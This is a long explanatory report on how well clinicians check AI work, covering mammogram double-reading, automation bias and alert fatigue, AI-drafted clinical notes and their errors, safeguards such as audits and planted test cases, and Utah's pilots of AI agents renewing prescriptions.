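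Breast screening already uses a second reader, so it is a good place to measure how well one person checks another's work. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either a radiologist or a commercial AI. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). They also made 68 of 1,314 correct first readings wrong (about 5%). Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses, which look more like cancer.

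These radiologists were more sceptical of the AI than of colleagues. The odds that they would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew who had read the scan first (19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they did not). Telling a reviewer which work is the AI's therefore seems worthwhile, and takes almost no effort. One author works for the AI's manufacturer. The women in the study were also far more likely to have cancer than women in ordinary screening, so the radiologists had more reason to stay alert.

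Automation bias can do little harm when the AI is rarely wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists. Twelve readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, and the AI helped readers more often than it hurt them. Specialists can also judge an AI well when it is weak at their task. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists read X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. When at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 instances. Those were majority opinions, though, and a pended order usually has one reviewer.

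### Why reviewers miss errors

A finished draft changes the question a reviewer asks. A doctor who starts from a blank form has to decide what the woman with high blood pressure needs, which includes checking her potassium. A doctor who opens a pended order for 20 milligrams of lisinopril may only check that the dose is reasonable, which it is, and not look at her potassium. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it helps when the draft is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong support lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI. The same review notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, so a doctor may be more likely to accept the lisinopril order if the potassium result is two clicks away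 than if it is beside the dose.

Anchoring also narrows what people look for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't notice it. Similarly, a doctor checking a dose may not notice that the patient is pregnant, even if that information is on the same screen.

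Vigilance declines even when the reviewer has no draft to anchor on. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed this in 2013 by slipping known cancers into the normal workflow of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of them, compared with about 12% when radiologists read the same images in a test where half of the cases were cancers. A doctor who signs 20 orders a day from an agent with a 0.1% error rate would meet an error about once every 50 working days. The doctors in the Pakistani trial met an error in half of their cases, so experiments like it probably overstate how many errors reviewers would catch at work.

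Researchers have measured the effect of time pressure less well, because most trials give doctors plenty of time. The Pakistani trial allowed 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, which is longer than clinicians usually spend on a repeat prescription. AI can also add to time pressure by giving people more to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the replies AI drafted for them. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had unneeded drafts to look at.

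Alert fatigue has almost the opposite cause from falling vigilance. It develops when warnings are common and most of them don't matter. Prescribing software has warned doctors about allergies and drug interactions for decades. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts in outpatient care. Expert reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate. The other half matter more here, because a doctor who keeps dismissing pointless warnings is more likely to dismiss the next one without reading it.

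Hospitals could easily recreate this problem by adding an AI checker that flags suspicious orders. Suppose the agent gets 2% of 10,000 orders wrong, and the checker flags 90% of the wrong orders and 5% of the correct ones. It would flag 180 wrong orders and 490 correct ones. Nearly three-quarters of the warnings would be false, despite the checker's seemingly good accuracy, and doctors would soon learn to click past them. If the agent improved but the checker did not, an even larger share would be false, reaching about 98% at an agent error rate of 0.1%.

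### Overruling correct output

Clinicians can also fail by ignoring good advice, and early studies of language models found a lot of this. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. A later trial, which NEJM Clinician summarises, gave 92 physicians five cases about treatment and testing, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better. They also took longer, and according to *AI Consilium* (2026) they didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

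Better ways for doctors and AI to work together close some of the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) studied 70 doctors using a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's and comment on where they disagreed. The table shows their results with those of two of the other trials. Because the trials used different tests, the useful comparison is within each row.

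| Trial | AI | Doctors | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 70 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with CORA's search | 46 | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In Everett and colleagues' study, the gap between assisted doctors and AI alone could have been due to chance. The AI also improved doctors' answers most on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the answers that would lead to action. When doctors saw the AI's answers after giving their own, their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

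The trial with the newest model used GPT-5.4 in April 2026 and appears in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated). The researchers drew 100 cases from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and asked 101 generalist physicians to write management plans, each with AI for some cases and without it for others. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they still scored below those of leading models working alone. The doctors had left out many appropriate suggestions from their conversations with the AI. If they had added every suggestion GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than GPT-5.4. Doctors who used the AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and some barely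 used it.

Physicians may have left out some of the AI's suggestions on purpose. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), which studied nine primary care physicians, notes that its scoring rewarded complete plans and ignored cost, while doctors usually write short notes that put the most important things first. The physicians took the AI's advice selectively. Their adherence to guidelines rose to 70.0%, and few of their edits made a plan worse. One physician rejected the AI's suggestion to start thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. Reviewers are there to make this kind of judgment, and a doctor who accepted every suggestion would score well on completeness without making it.

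Broader evidence also gives some support for keeping both the clinician and the AI. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did only slightly worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* adds that they outperformed people without AI in 85% of the studies. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that combined diagnoses from doctors and language models beat doctors alone and models alone on more than 2,000 written cases. Those combinations used the knowledge of both, but a reviewer who has already read the AI's answer no longer gives an independent opinion.

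These trials are also hard to apply to pended orders. In a chat window, a doctor has to copy a suggestion into the plan, so it is easiest for a busy doctor to leave it out, whereas the easiest thing to do with a pended order is sign it. Doctors approving an agent's orders will therefore probably reject correct work less often than the doctors in these trials did, and let more errors through. Routine practice may differ in other ways too. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who did and didn't receive a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient, and found no detectable difference between them. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot, but they may have either checked its work carefully or paid it little attention.

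### Whether better models solve the problem

Newer models help doctors more. GPT-4 barely changed diagnostic scores in 2024, while GPT-5.4 improved plans for harder, specialist-level questions two years later. But the gap between assisted doctors and AI alone remains, and so does the effect of planted errors. The Pakistani group again had to insert the errors themselves in their second trial, which used ChatGPT-5.1. A doctor reading a planted error can't see how good the underlying model is, so upgrading the model doesn't directly change how often doctors catch these errors, and growing trust may make them catch fewer.

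A better model does change the number and kind of errors that remain. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, and found that more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as not suggesting a necessary test. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% depending on the system. Doing nothing would have carried that potential in 37% of cases, so even the weakest system was safer than no advice. But reviewers find omissions the hardest errors to spot.

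### Loss of skill

A reviewer's catch rate also depends on skills that may fade if AI does the work. The most discussed evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced AI to highlight polyps. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that this rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the fall was real, doctors who had grown used to the AI found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 when they worked without it.

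Other explanations are possible because nobody randomised the doctors or the patients. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Even colonoscopies done with the AI in that period had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than the rate before the AI arrived, and a loss of unaided skill can't easily explain that. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed thousands of procedures to lose a skill, though they could have lost a habit of attention. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* calls the effect a possible dependence and says it is uncertain whether changes in focus or gaze explain it.

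*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that evidence is scarce on whether these tools improve or erode skill. There is even less evidence for prescribing. Spotting a polyp on a moving image is a perceptual skill that probably needs constant practice, while the knowledge that kidney disease changes a drug's dose may last longer without it. The Polish result is a reason to measure doctors' unaided performance before an agent is introduced and every year afterwards, but it is too weak to justify rejecting a useful agent.

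### What the remedies achieve

Having doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's may not be enough to prevent anchoring. Everett and colleagues randomised doctors to see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Overall scores were about the same, 85% and 82%, and doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This trial planted no errors, though, and answering first should matter most when the AI is wrong. Chanda and colleagues' doctors answered first, but still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA contradicted them. The AI can also anchor on the doctor's answer. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) addresses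 the same problem. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should keep the doctor's answer away from the model until the model has finished.

Showing doctors a measure of uncertainty has better support, though from a single trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect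 of the lights from that of the accuracy figure. The lights would also mislead doctors whenever all three models shared the error, and a green light on a wrong order might be worse than no light.

Having a model express doubt may help less. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, experts who worked with a model trained to recognise and explain uncertainty got better at recognising it, but their diagnoses were not much more accurate. Explanations have helped even less. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and images explaining the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce this loss.

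Planted test cases are promising, mainly as a way to measure reviewers. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. A hospital could likewise insert an occasional wrong order into a doctor's queue and count how many the doctor stops, as long as the software blocks any that the doctor signs. Evans and colleagues' experiment shows that planted cases can work in a real clinical service. They may also make reviewers more vigilant, but this is less certain. In laboratory search tasks, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. The same may not hold for a doctor approving prescriptions at the end of a clinic, but a hospital that runs test cases would learn whether it does.

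Asking doctors for a written reason can change their behaviour. In a trial by Meeker and colleagues (2016), software prompted doctors to justify any antibiotic for an infection that antibiotics don't treat, and the justification appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2%, compared with a fall from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices without any of the trial's interventions, so the prompt accounted for about seven percentage points of the drop. If doctors must explain every rejection of an AI agent's order but can approve one without comment, agreeing becomes the easier choice. It would be safer to ask for a reason when an order is risky or unusual, whether the doctor accepts it or not. Even then, doctors who see the prompt too often will type "reviewed" instead of giving a reason.

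The evidence for limiting doctors' review workloads is indirect. American rules allow a laboratory technologist to screen no more than 100 cervical smear slides a day, because tired people miss abnormal cells. The same reasoning applies to a doctor with 200 orders waiting for a signature, but trials of language models haven't varied the number of cases per doctor. A hospital would therefore have to set its own limit by tracking how the share of errors its doctors catch changes over a shift. It would also need enough doctors to review the cases above each doctor's limit, which is hardest to arrange in the clinics that most want the agent.

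### Plausible catch rates

No study has measured how many wrong prescriptions a doctor catches when approving an AI agent's orders in routine care. The closest experiments provide rough estimates, but for different tasks.

| Task | Plausible share of errors caught | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error inside a drafted message | About a third | Biro and colleagues' simulation |
| Rejecting wrong advice on a clinical question | About a third overall, and two-thirds if the doctor already had the right answer | Chanda and colleagues |
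| Dismissing a false mark on a mammogram | A fifth to nearly two-thirds, depending on the finding | Sossavi and colleagues |
| Noticing that a needed test or referral is missing | Probably less than a third | No direct measurement; inferred from how anchoring works |

Catch rates in real practice will probably fall towards the lower end, since errors are rarer and time is shorter. A doctor who knows the patient could do better, and so could a pharmacist checking a dose against a known maximum, which is quick and has a clear answer. A catch rate of 90% or more is plausible only for checks like the pharmacist's, and it would be unwise to plan on it when the doctor has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning.

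If clinicians caught one-third of wrong orders, about 133 of every 200 would still reach patients. For the dangerous ones, a hospital needs protection that doesn't depend on a clinician's attention. For example, a record system that blocks a higher dose of lisinopril unless there is a recent potassium result protects the patient from a missed test, even when her doctor signs without looking.

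## Signing notes written by AI

A record system can block a risky dose of lisinopril because the potassium result is stored in a field that software can read. Much of what patients tell their doctors is instead written as prose in the note, and AI now drafts many of those notes. Clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system use AI for 64.2% of the notes it can draft, according to Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. A clinician still has to sign each note, but nobody has measured how many of the errors in these drafts remain in the signed notes.

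### From conversation to signature

An ambient scribe is software that records a visit and drafts the note. The doctor starts an app, usually on a phone, and talks to the patient as normal. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model summarises it under standard headings such as history, examination, and assessment and plan. The doctor inserts some or all of these sections into the record, edits them and signs. Unlike dictation software, which only has to type what the doctor tells it to, a scribe has to leave things out, and as *For the record* points out, deciding what a note can safely omit takes judgement.

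Errors can enter at each step. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found most kinds of error. Some looked like mishearings. One note recorded Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an allergy tablet. In another, the patient's name was inaudible in the recording, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Other errors came from the summary. When a clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace, two scribes recorded the splint as fitted. Two scribes also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A summary can also attribute one person's facts to another, as when a scribe at the University of California, Davis, listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

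A microphone also misses anything that nobody says aloud, such as the label on a medicine box the patient holds up. Newer scribes can fill some gaps from the patient's record. Ambience and Abridge launched features in February and March 2026 that draw on earlier visits, medication lists and test results, according to a guide by the software company Respan (2026). These features could restore a fact missing from the conversation, but could also copy an old mistake into a new note.

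### How many notes contain errors

The best evidence from real visits comes from UC Davis, where 31 physicians tried an AI scribe in July and August 2024. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked them to check a sample of the AI's drafts from their own visits, usually within hours of the visit. In 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%), the physician found an error that they thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians were volunteers judging from memory and could only report errors they noticed, so the true rate may be higher.

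Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, instead played eight acted British consultations to seven AI scribes and compared each note with a checked transcript. Four doctors rated how serious the errors were. The two studies used different scales and slightly different categories, but in both, omissions were the most common error and inventions were more likely to be serious.

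| Type of error | Draper: share of all errors | Draper: share of these rated serious | Taylor: share of notes affected | Taylor: share of these rated serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% | 18.0% | 11% |
| Wrong or misattributed fact | 8.3% | 17.6% | 9.3% | 15% |
| Invention | 7.8% | 18.8% | 11.5% | 22% |

Omissions were so common in Draper and colleagues' study that they still made up 60% of the serious errors. Error rates are much lower when counted per sentence rather than per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences, in which 1.47% were invented and the omission rate was 3.45%. A long note can contain dozens of sentences, so even a low error rate per sentence can mean that many notes contain errors.

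The standard that reviewers apply matters even more. Fox and colleagues used one AI model to search 565 notes for possible errors. The same model and one from a different developer then separately challenged each finding, with instructions to reject it if they reasonably could. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. For 115 of the notes, the researchers then told the harsher of the two reviewing models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of these notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates therefore learns little unless it knows how each vendor counted errors.

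Doctors' own notes are also imperfect. In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, although clinicians may have left out some details deliberately. The few direct comparisons tend to favour doctors' notes over AI notes. One vendor found invented information in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits.

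### What clinicians change before signing

Clinicians do correct the clinical content of AI-drafted notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. Forty per cent of the edits involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses (an edit could involve several of these). In one edit, a clinician changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 milligrams. Only 7.2% concerned tone or how certain the note sounded. However, the researchers chose notes that clinicians had edited, and didn't look for errors that the clinicians had missed.

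Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit. At UC Davis, the median note had 9% of its words changed, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Doctors left 14.9% of notes unchanged. They weren't necessarily careless, because the physicians who checked drafts found nothing wrong in about two-thirds of them. Some editing has little to do with safety. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes faced more scrutiny over billing or legal risk reported spending more effort on corrections and rewriting.

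The largest set of editing times comes from Capio, a healthcare provider in Sweden. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, found a median of 93 seconds between the first and last edit. This is a poor measure of review because it leaves out any reading before the first edit and includes interruptions. Another 138,196 notes, 37% of the original total, had no recorded edits. The researchers couldn't tell whether clinicians had accepted these notes, corrected them later in the main record system or discarded them. The software enforces a review period before a note can enter the record, but this doesn't ensure that anyone reads the note. Some of the researchers work for the scribe's maker.

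### Time saved and burnout

Hospitals buy scribes mainly to reduce paperwork and burnout, and the benefits look real but modest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two scribes or to work as usual. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with working as usual. With Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the difference was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which may have diluted the effect. Burnout and workload scores improved somewhat in both scribe groups. On average, physicians said clinically significant inaccuracies happened "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event.

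Afshar and Baumann's trial randomly assigned 66 clinicians in Wisconsin to start using a scribe in one of three waves. Clinicians with a scribe spent about 20 fewer minutes a day on notes, after the researchers excluded extreme values. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4% with the scribe. The clinicians had volunteered and knew when they had the scribe, which could have influenced their answers about exhaustion. In a larger study without randomisation, cited in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions and linked scribes to a similar saving of 16 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the overall evidence on documentation time as low-certainty.

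These savings leave little time for more careful review. A doctor with 16 half-hour appointments in a day would save about one minute per visit at Rotenstein's rate. A rule requiring an extra minute of reading per note would use up that saving, although the doctor might still find the day less tiring.

### How a missing allergy reaches an order

Suppose the woman with high blood pressure mentions at the end of a visit that amoxicillin, a common type of penicillin, once made her face swell. The scribe leaves this out of the note. Her doctor checks the part about lisinopril, finds it correct and signs. The doctor also forgets to add the allergy to her allergy list, a separate field that prescribing software checks. If the note had included the allergy, someone reading it might have updated the list.

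Four months later, she sees another doctor about her knee. The scribe now draws on her record, finds no allergies listed and writes "no known drug allergies". Unlike the first note, which only omitted a fact, this one states something false, and a doctor has signed it. Similar errors have occurred in tests. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known" in a simulated medication history. Fox and colleagues found a note that listed no allergy status beside a new prescription, even though the patient had answered the clinician's question about allergies.

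The sentence is then copied into later notes. Clinicians have long copied text this way, and Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which 54% to 78% of the text in hospital notes was duplicated. After a year, the woman's record contains three signed notes in which she is listed as having no drug allergies. They look like three separate confirmations, but all three stem from the same omission.

She then develops a chest infection, and an agent prepares an order for amoxicillin, citing the three notes as evidence that the drug is safe for her. The automatic check passes because the allergy list is empty, and the doctor approving the order sees a sensible drug with sources attached. The pharmacist may have the same empty list. In that case, the mistake will be caught only if someone asks her about allergies or she recognises the drug's name. Chains of AI agents can make such errors worse. Aránguiz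 Dias and colleagues cite research in which agents that rarely invented facts on their own did so nearly 14% of the time when working in sequence, because early errors led later agents to fabricate.

An invented allergy can also do harm. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

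Notes can wait longer for review than orders can, but not indefinitely. The amoxicillin order had to be right before the woman took her first capsule, whereas the first note could have stayed wrong for days without hurting her. But the note has no end date, unlike the order, which would have ended after a week's treatment, and correcting the note a year later would leave the copies unchanged. The doctor is also likely to forget a passing remark about amoxicillin within days, and there may be no recording to check (the Swedish scribe, for example, doesn't store its audio).

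Hospitals could also protect patients by requiring an agent to treat allergies as unknown unless the record shows who last asked the patient and when. Without that information, the agent would have to get an answer before preparing the amoxicillin order, however many old notes listed allergies as "none".

### Should every note need a signature?

The best argument for having the clinician sign is that they were in the room. Spotting an omission in a note depends on remembering what the patient said. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) notes that relying on memory brings back some of the work that scribes are supposed to remove. But no auditor or second AI model has the clinician's memory of the visit. Doctors may also be better at finding omissions than expected. Fox and colleagues' companion study cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians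 caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors.

A signature also shows the next reader whom to ask, and the clinician who signs has a professional reason to get the note right. Regulators depend on the clinician's review too. Fox and colleagues explain that this review is why a scribe that summarises visits doesn't count as a medical device in Great Britain.

One objection is that a signature on an unread note proves only that someone clicked a button. It may also do harm, because a later doctor will reasonably trust a signed note more than a raw draft. Nobody can tell from the signature alone whether the doctor read the note closely and found it correct or never opened it. Automation bias makes this problem worse as a scribe proves reliable. Henry reports that the American Medical Association has responded by recommending training before anyone uses AI in the medical record,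 but training can't give doctors more time to read.

This objection is persuasive against treating the signature as evidence that someone has checked every sentence. It is a weaker argument for removing the signature, because an unsigned note would have the same errors and nobody responsible for correcting them. The signature would be more accurate if it covered only what the clinician had confirmed.

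### Alternatives to reading the whole note

Hospitals could ask clinicians to confirm a few high-risk items instead of the whole note. Fox and colleagues recommend checking five things: allergies and medicines, whether an examination took place, the patient's identity, the doctor's diagnosis, and plans that the note records as already carried out. Errors of these kinds account for 345 of their 618 verified findings (56%). A short screen could list the items as questions, such as "Did the patient mention any allergies?" Questions would prompt the doctor to remember the conversation, which a finished paragraph might not do. This is probably the best use of a spare minute, but no trial has tested it, and it would miss important facts outside these items. At UC Davis, one of the more serious errors was a note that left out a patient's weight loss and fatigue.

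Linking each statement to the recording mainly helps catch inventions. If the software must attach the exact words from the transcript to every statement, it can flag a telephone "examination" that has no source. A link can still mislead when the speaker corrects themselves. The clinician in the thumb splint example did say "thumb spica", the splint's medical name, but immediately took it back, and the link would lead only to the retracted words. Links also can't reveal a missing allergy, because the note has no statement about it to link.

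Software can look for omissions by working from the transcript to the note. Fox and colleagues' companion study tested AI checkers on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. Results improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method caught 36.9% of notes with an omission, and 58.9% of those whose omission was rated critical, while wrongly flagging 6.2% of good notes. The method is useful as an extra check but too weak to replace the clinician. It also requires the hospital to keep a transcript at least until the check is complete.

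Labels could show later readers which sentences came from AI and whether a clinician had confirmed them. Breast screening offers some indirect support, since radiologists corrected more errors when they knew whether a colleague or an AI had read the scan first. But a general "written with AI" label would soon appear on most notes, and readers would learn to ignore it. A specific label such as "Allergies not confirmed with patient" would be more useful, provided it stayed with the sentence whenever someone copied it. An agent could also follow a rule based on that label, such as not preparing an antibiotic order until someone had asked the patient about allergies.

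Sampled audits can reveal patterns that individual doctors miss. Fox and colleagues found 53 cases of a note leaving out the diagnosis the clinician had stated, all from one scribe. Audits also have to continue after launch, because vendors can change a scribe without telling the hospital. Wisconsin tests for sudden shifts in how clinicians use and edit notes over rolling two-week periods, and the Swedish system has monthly audits for invented or omitted content.

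An audit can be cheap, as Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to check 565 notes, or less than a dollar each. But the auditor has to be able to find the errors that matter. Afshar and Baumann report an average thoroughness score of 4.57 out of 5 across 7,966 sampled notes. Their monitoring uses a language model to grade quality, and such models are weakest at finding omissions, so the score is only mildly reassuring. Hospitals should have clinicians check some of the sampled notes against transcripts. They also need a way to trace and correct every copy of an error that an audit finds.

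## Moving from approval to later review: the Utah prescribing pilots

Utah is testing whether physicians can review an AI agent's prescriptions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand. The state runs a regulatory sandbox, a programme that waives specific rules for a limited time so a company can test a product under monitoring. Its first prescribing pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose agent renews existing prescriptions. At first, a physician approves every renewal. If the results are good enough, the agent will send renewals to pharmacies itself, and physicians will review all of them afterwards, and later only a sample.

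### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Suppose the woman taking lisinopril has run out of refills. She creates a free account, acknowledges a notice that she is dealing with AI, and proves her identity through an outside company. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity. Next, the system checks Surescripts, a national network of dispensed prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician.

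The agent then interviews her in an eight-part assessment. It has to confirm the drug, the dose and how she takes it, establish what she takes it for, and ask whether it is working. It screens for side effects and interactions with her other medicines and supplements. It also asks about new illnesses and any blood tests she is due, confirms her allergies, and asks about symptoms related to the drug or her condition. If guidelines support a renewal, her pharmacy receives a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI system. Otherwise the case goes to a physician. She or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

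The agent may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Her current dose isn't controlling her blood pressure, so under these limits the agent should refer her. But it can detect the problem only if it asks for her readings and she has them. If she just says she feels fine, she could receive another 90 days of a dose that is too low.

The formulary, the list of drugs the agent may renew, had 192 entries when the parties signed. Most are common long-term medicines such as statins, inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and lisinopril. Some carry more risk. Apixaban and rivaroxaban prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, can also cause dangerous ones. One headache tablet contains butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming, although the proposal describes the list as having low potential for abuse.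 After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician in person or by video.

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its AI and a clinician chose the same leading diagnosis 81% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study. The study tested how well the AI assessed new complaints, so it is weak evidence about renewals, where the main task is to notice when an established treatment has become unsuitable.

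### The phases and how far each pilot has got

Physicians review Doctronic's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription goes out. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. In the third phase, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a separate analysis of escalated cases every quarter. The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but doesn't set a pass mark. It also protects the physician named on each renewal from professional discipline for relying on the agent.

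Legion Health's agreement is narrower and stricter. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the pilot covers only renewals of psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as SSRI antidepressants. It excludes antipsychotics, benzodiazepines and other controlled drugs. Patients with signs of suicidal thinking, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects go to a human clinician. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second.

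In October 2026, Nolla Health's pilot became Utah's first AI pilot for initial prescriptions, in this case for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 common drugs | Renewing psychiatric maintenance drugs | First prescriptions for acne |
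| First stage | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Second stage | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | Weekly samples |

Nolla has the shortest first stage but arguably the harder task. A renewal has two safeguards that a first prescription lacks, since a clinician chose the drug and the patient has already taken it. Acne is rarely dangerous, but some acne drugs can harm a pregnancy.

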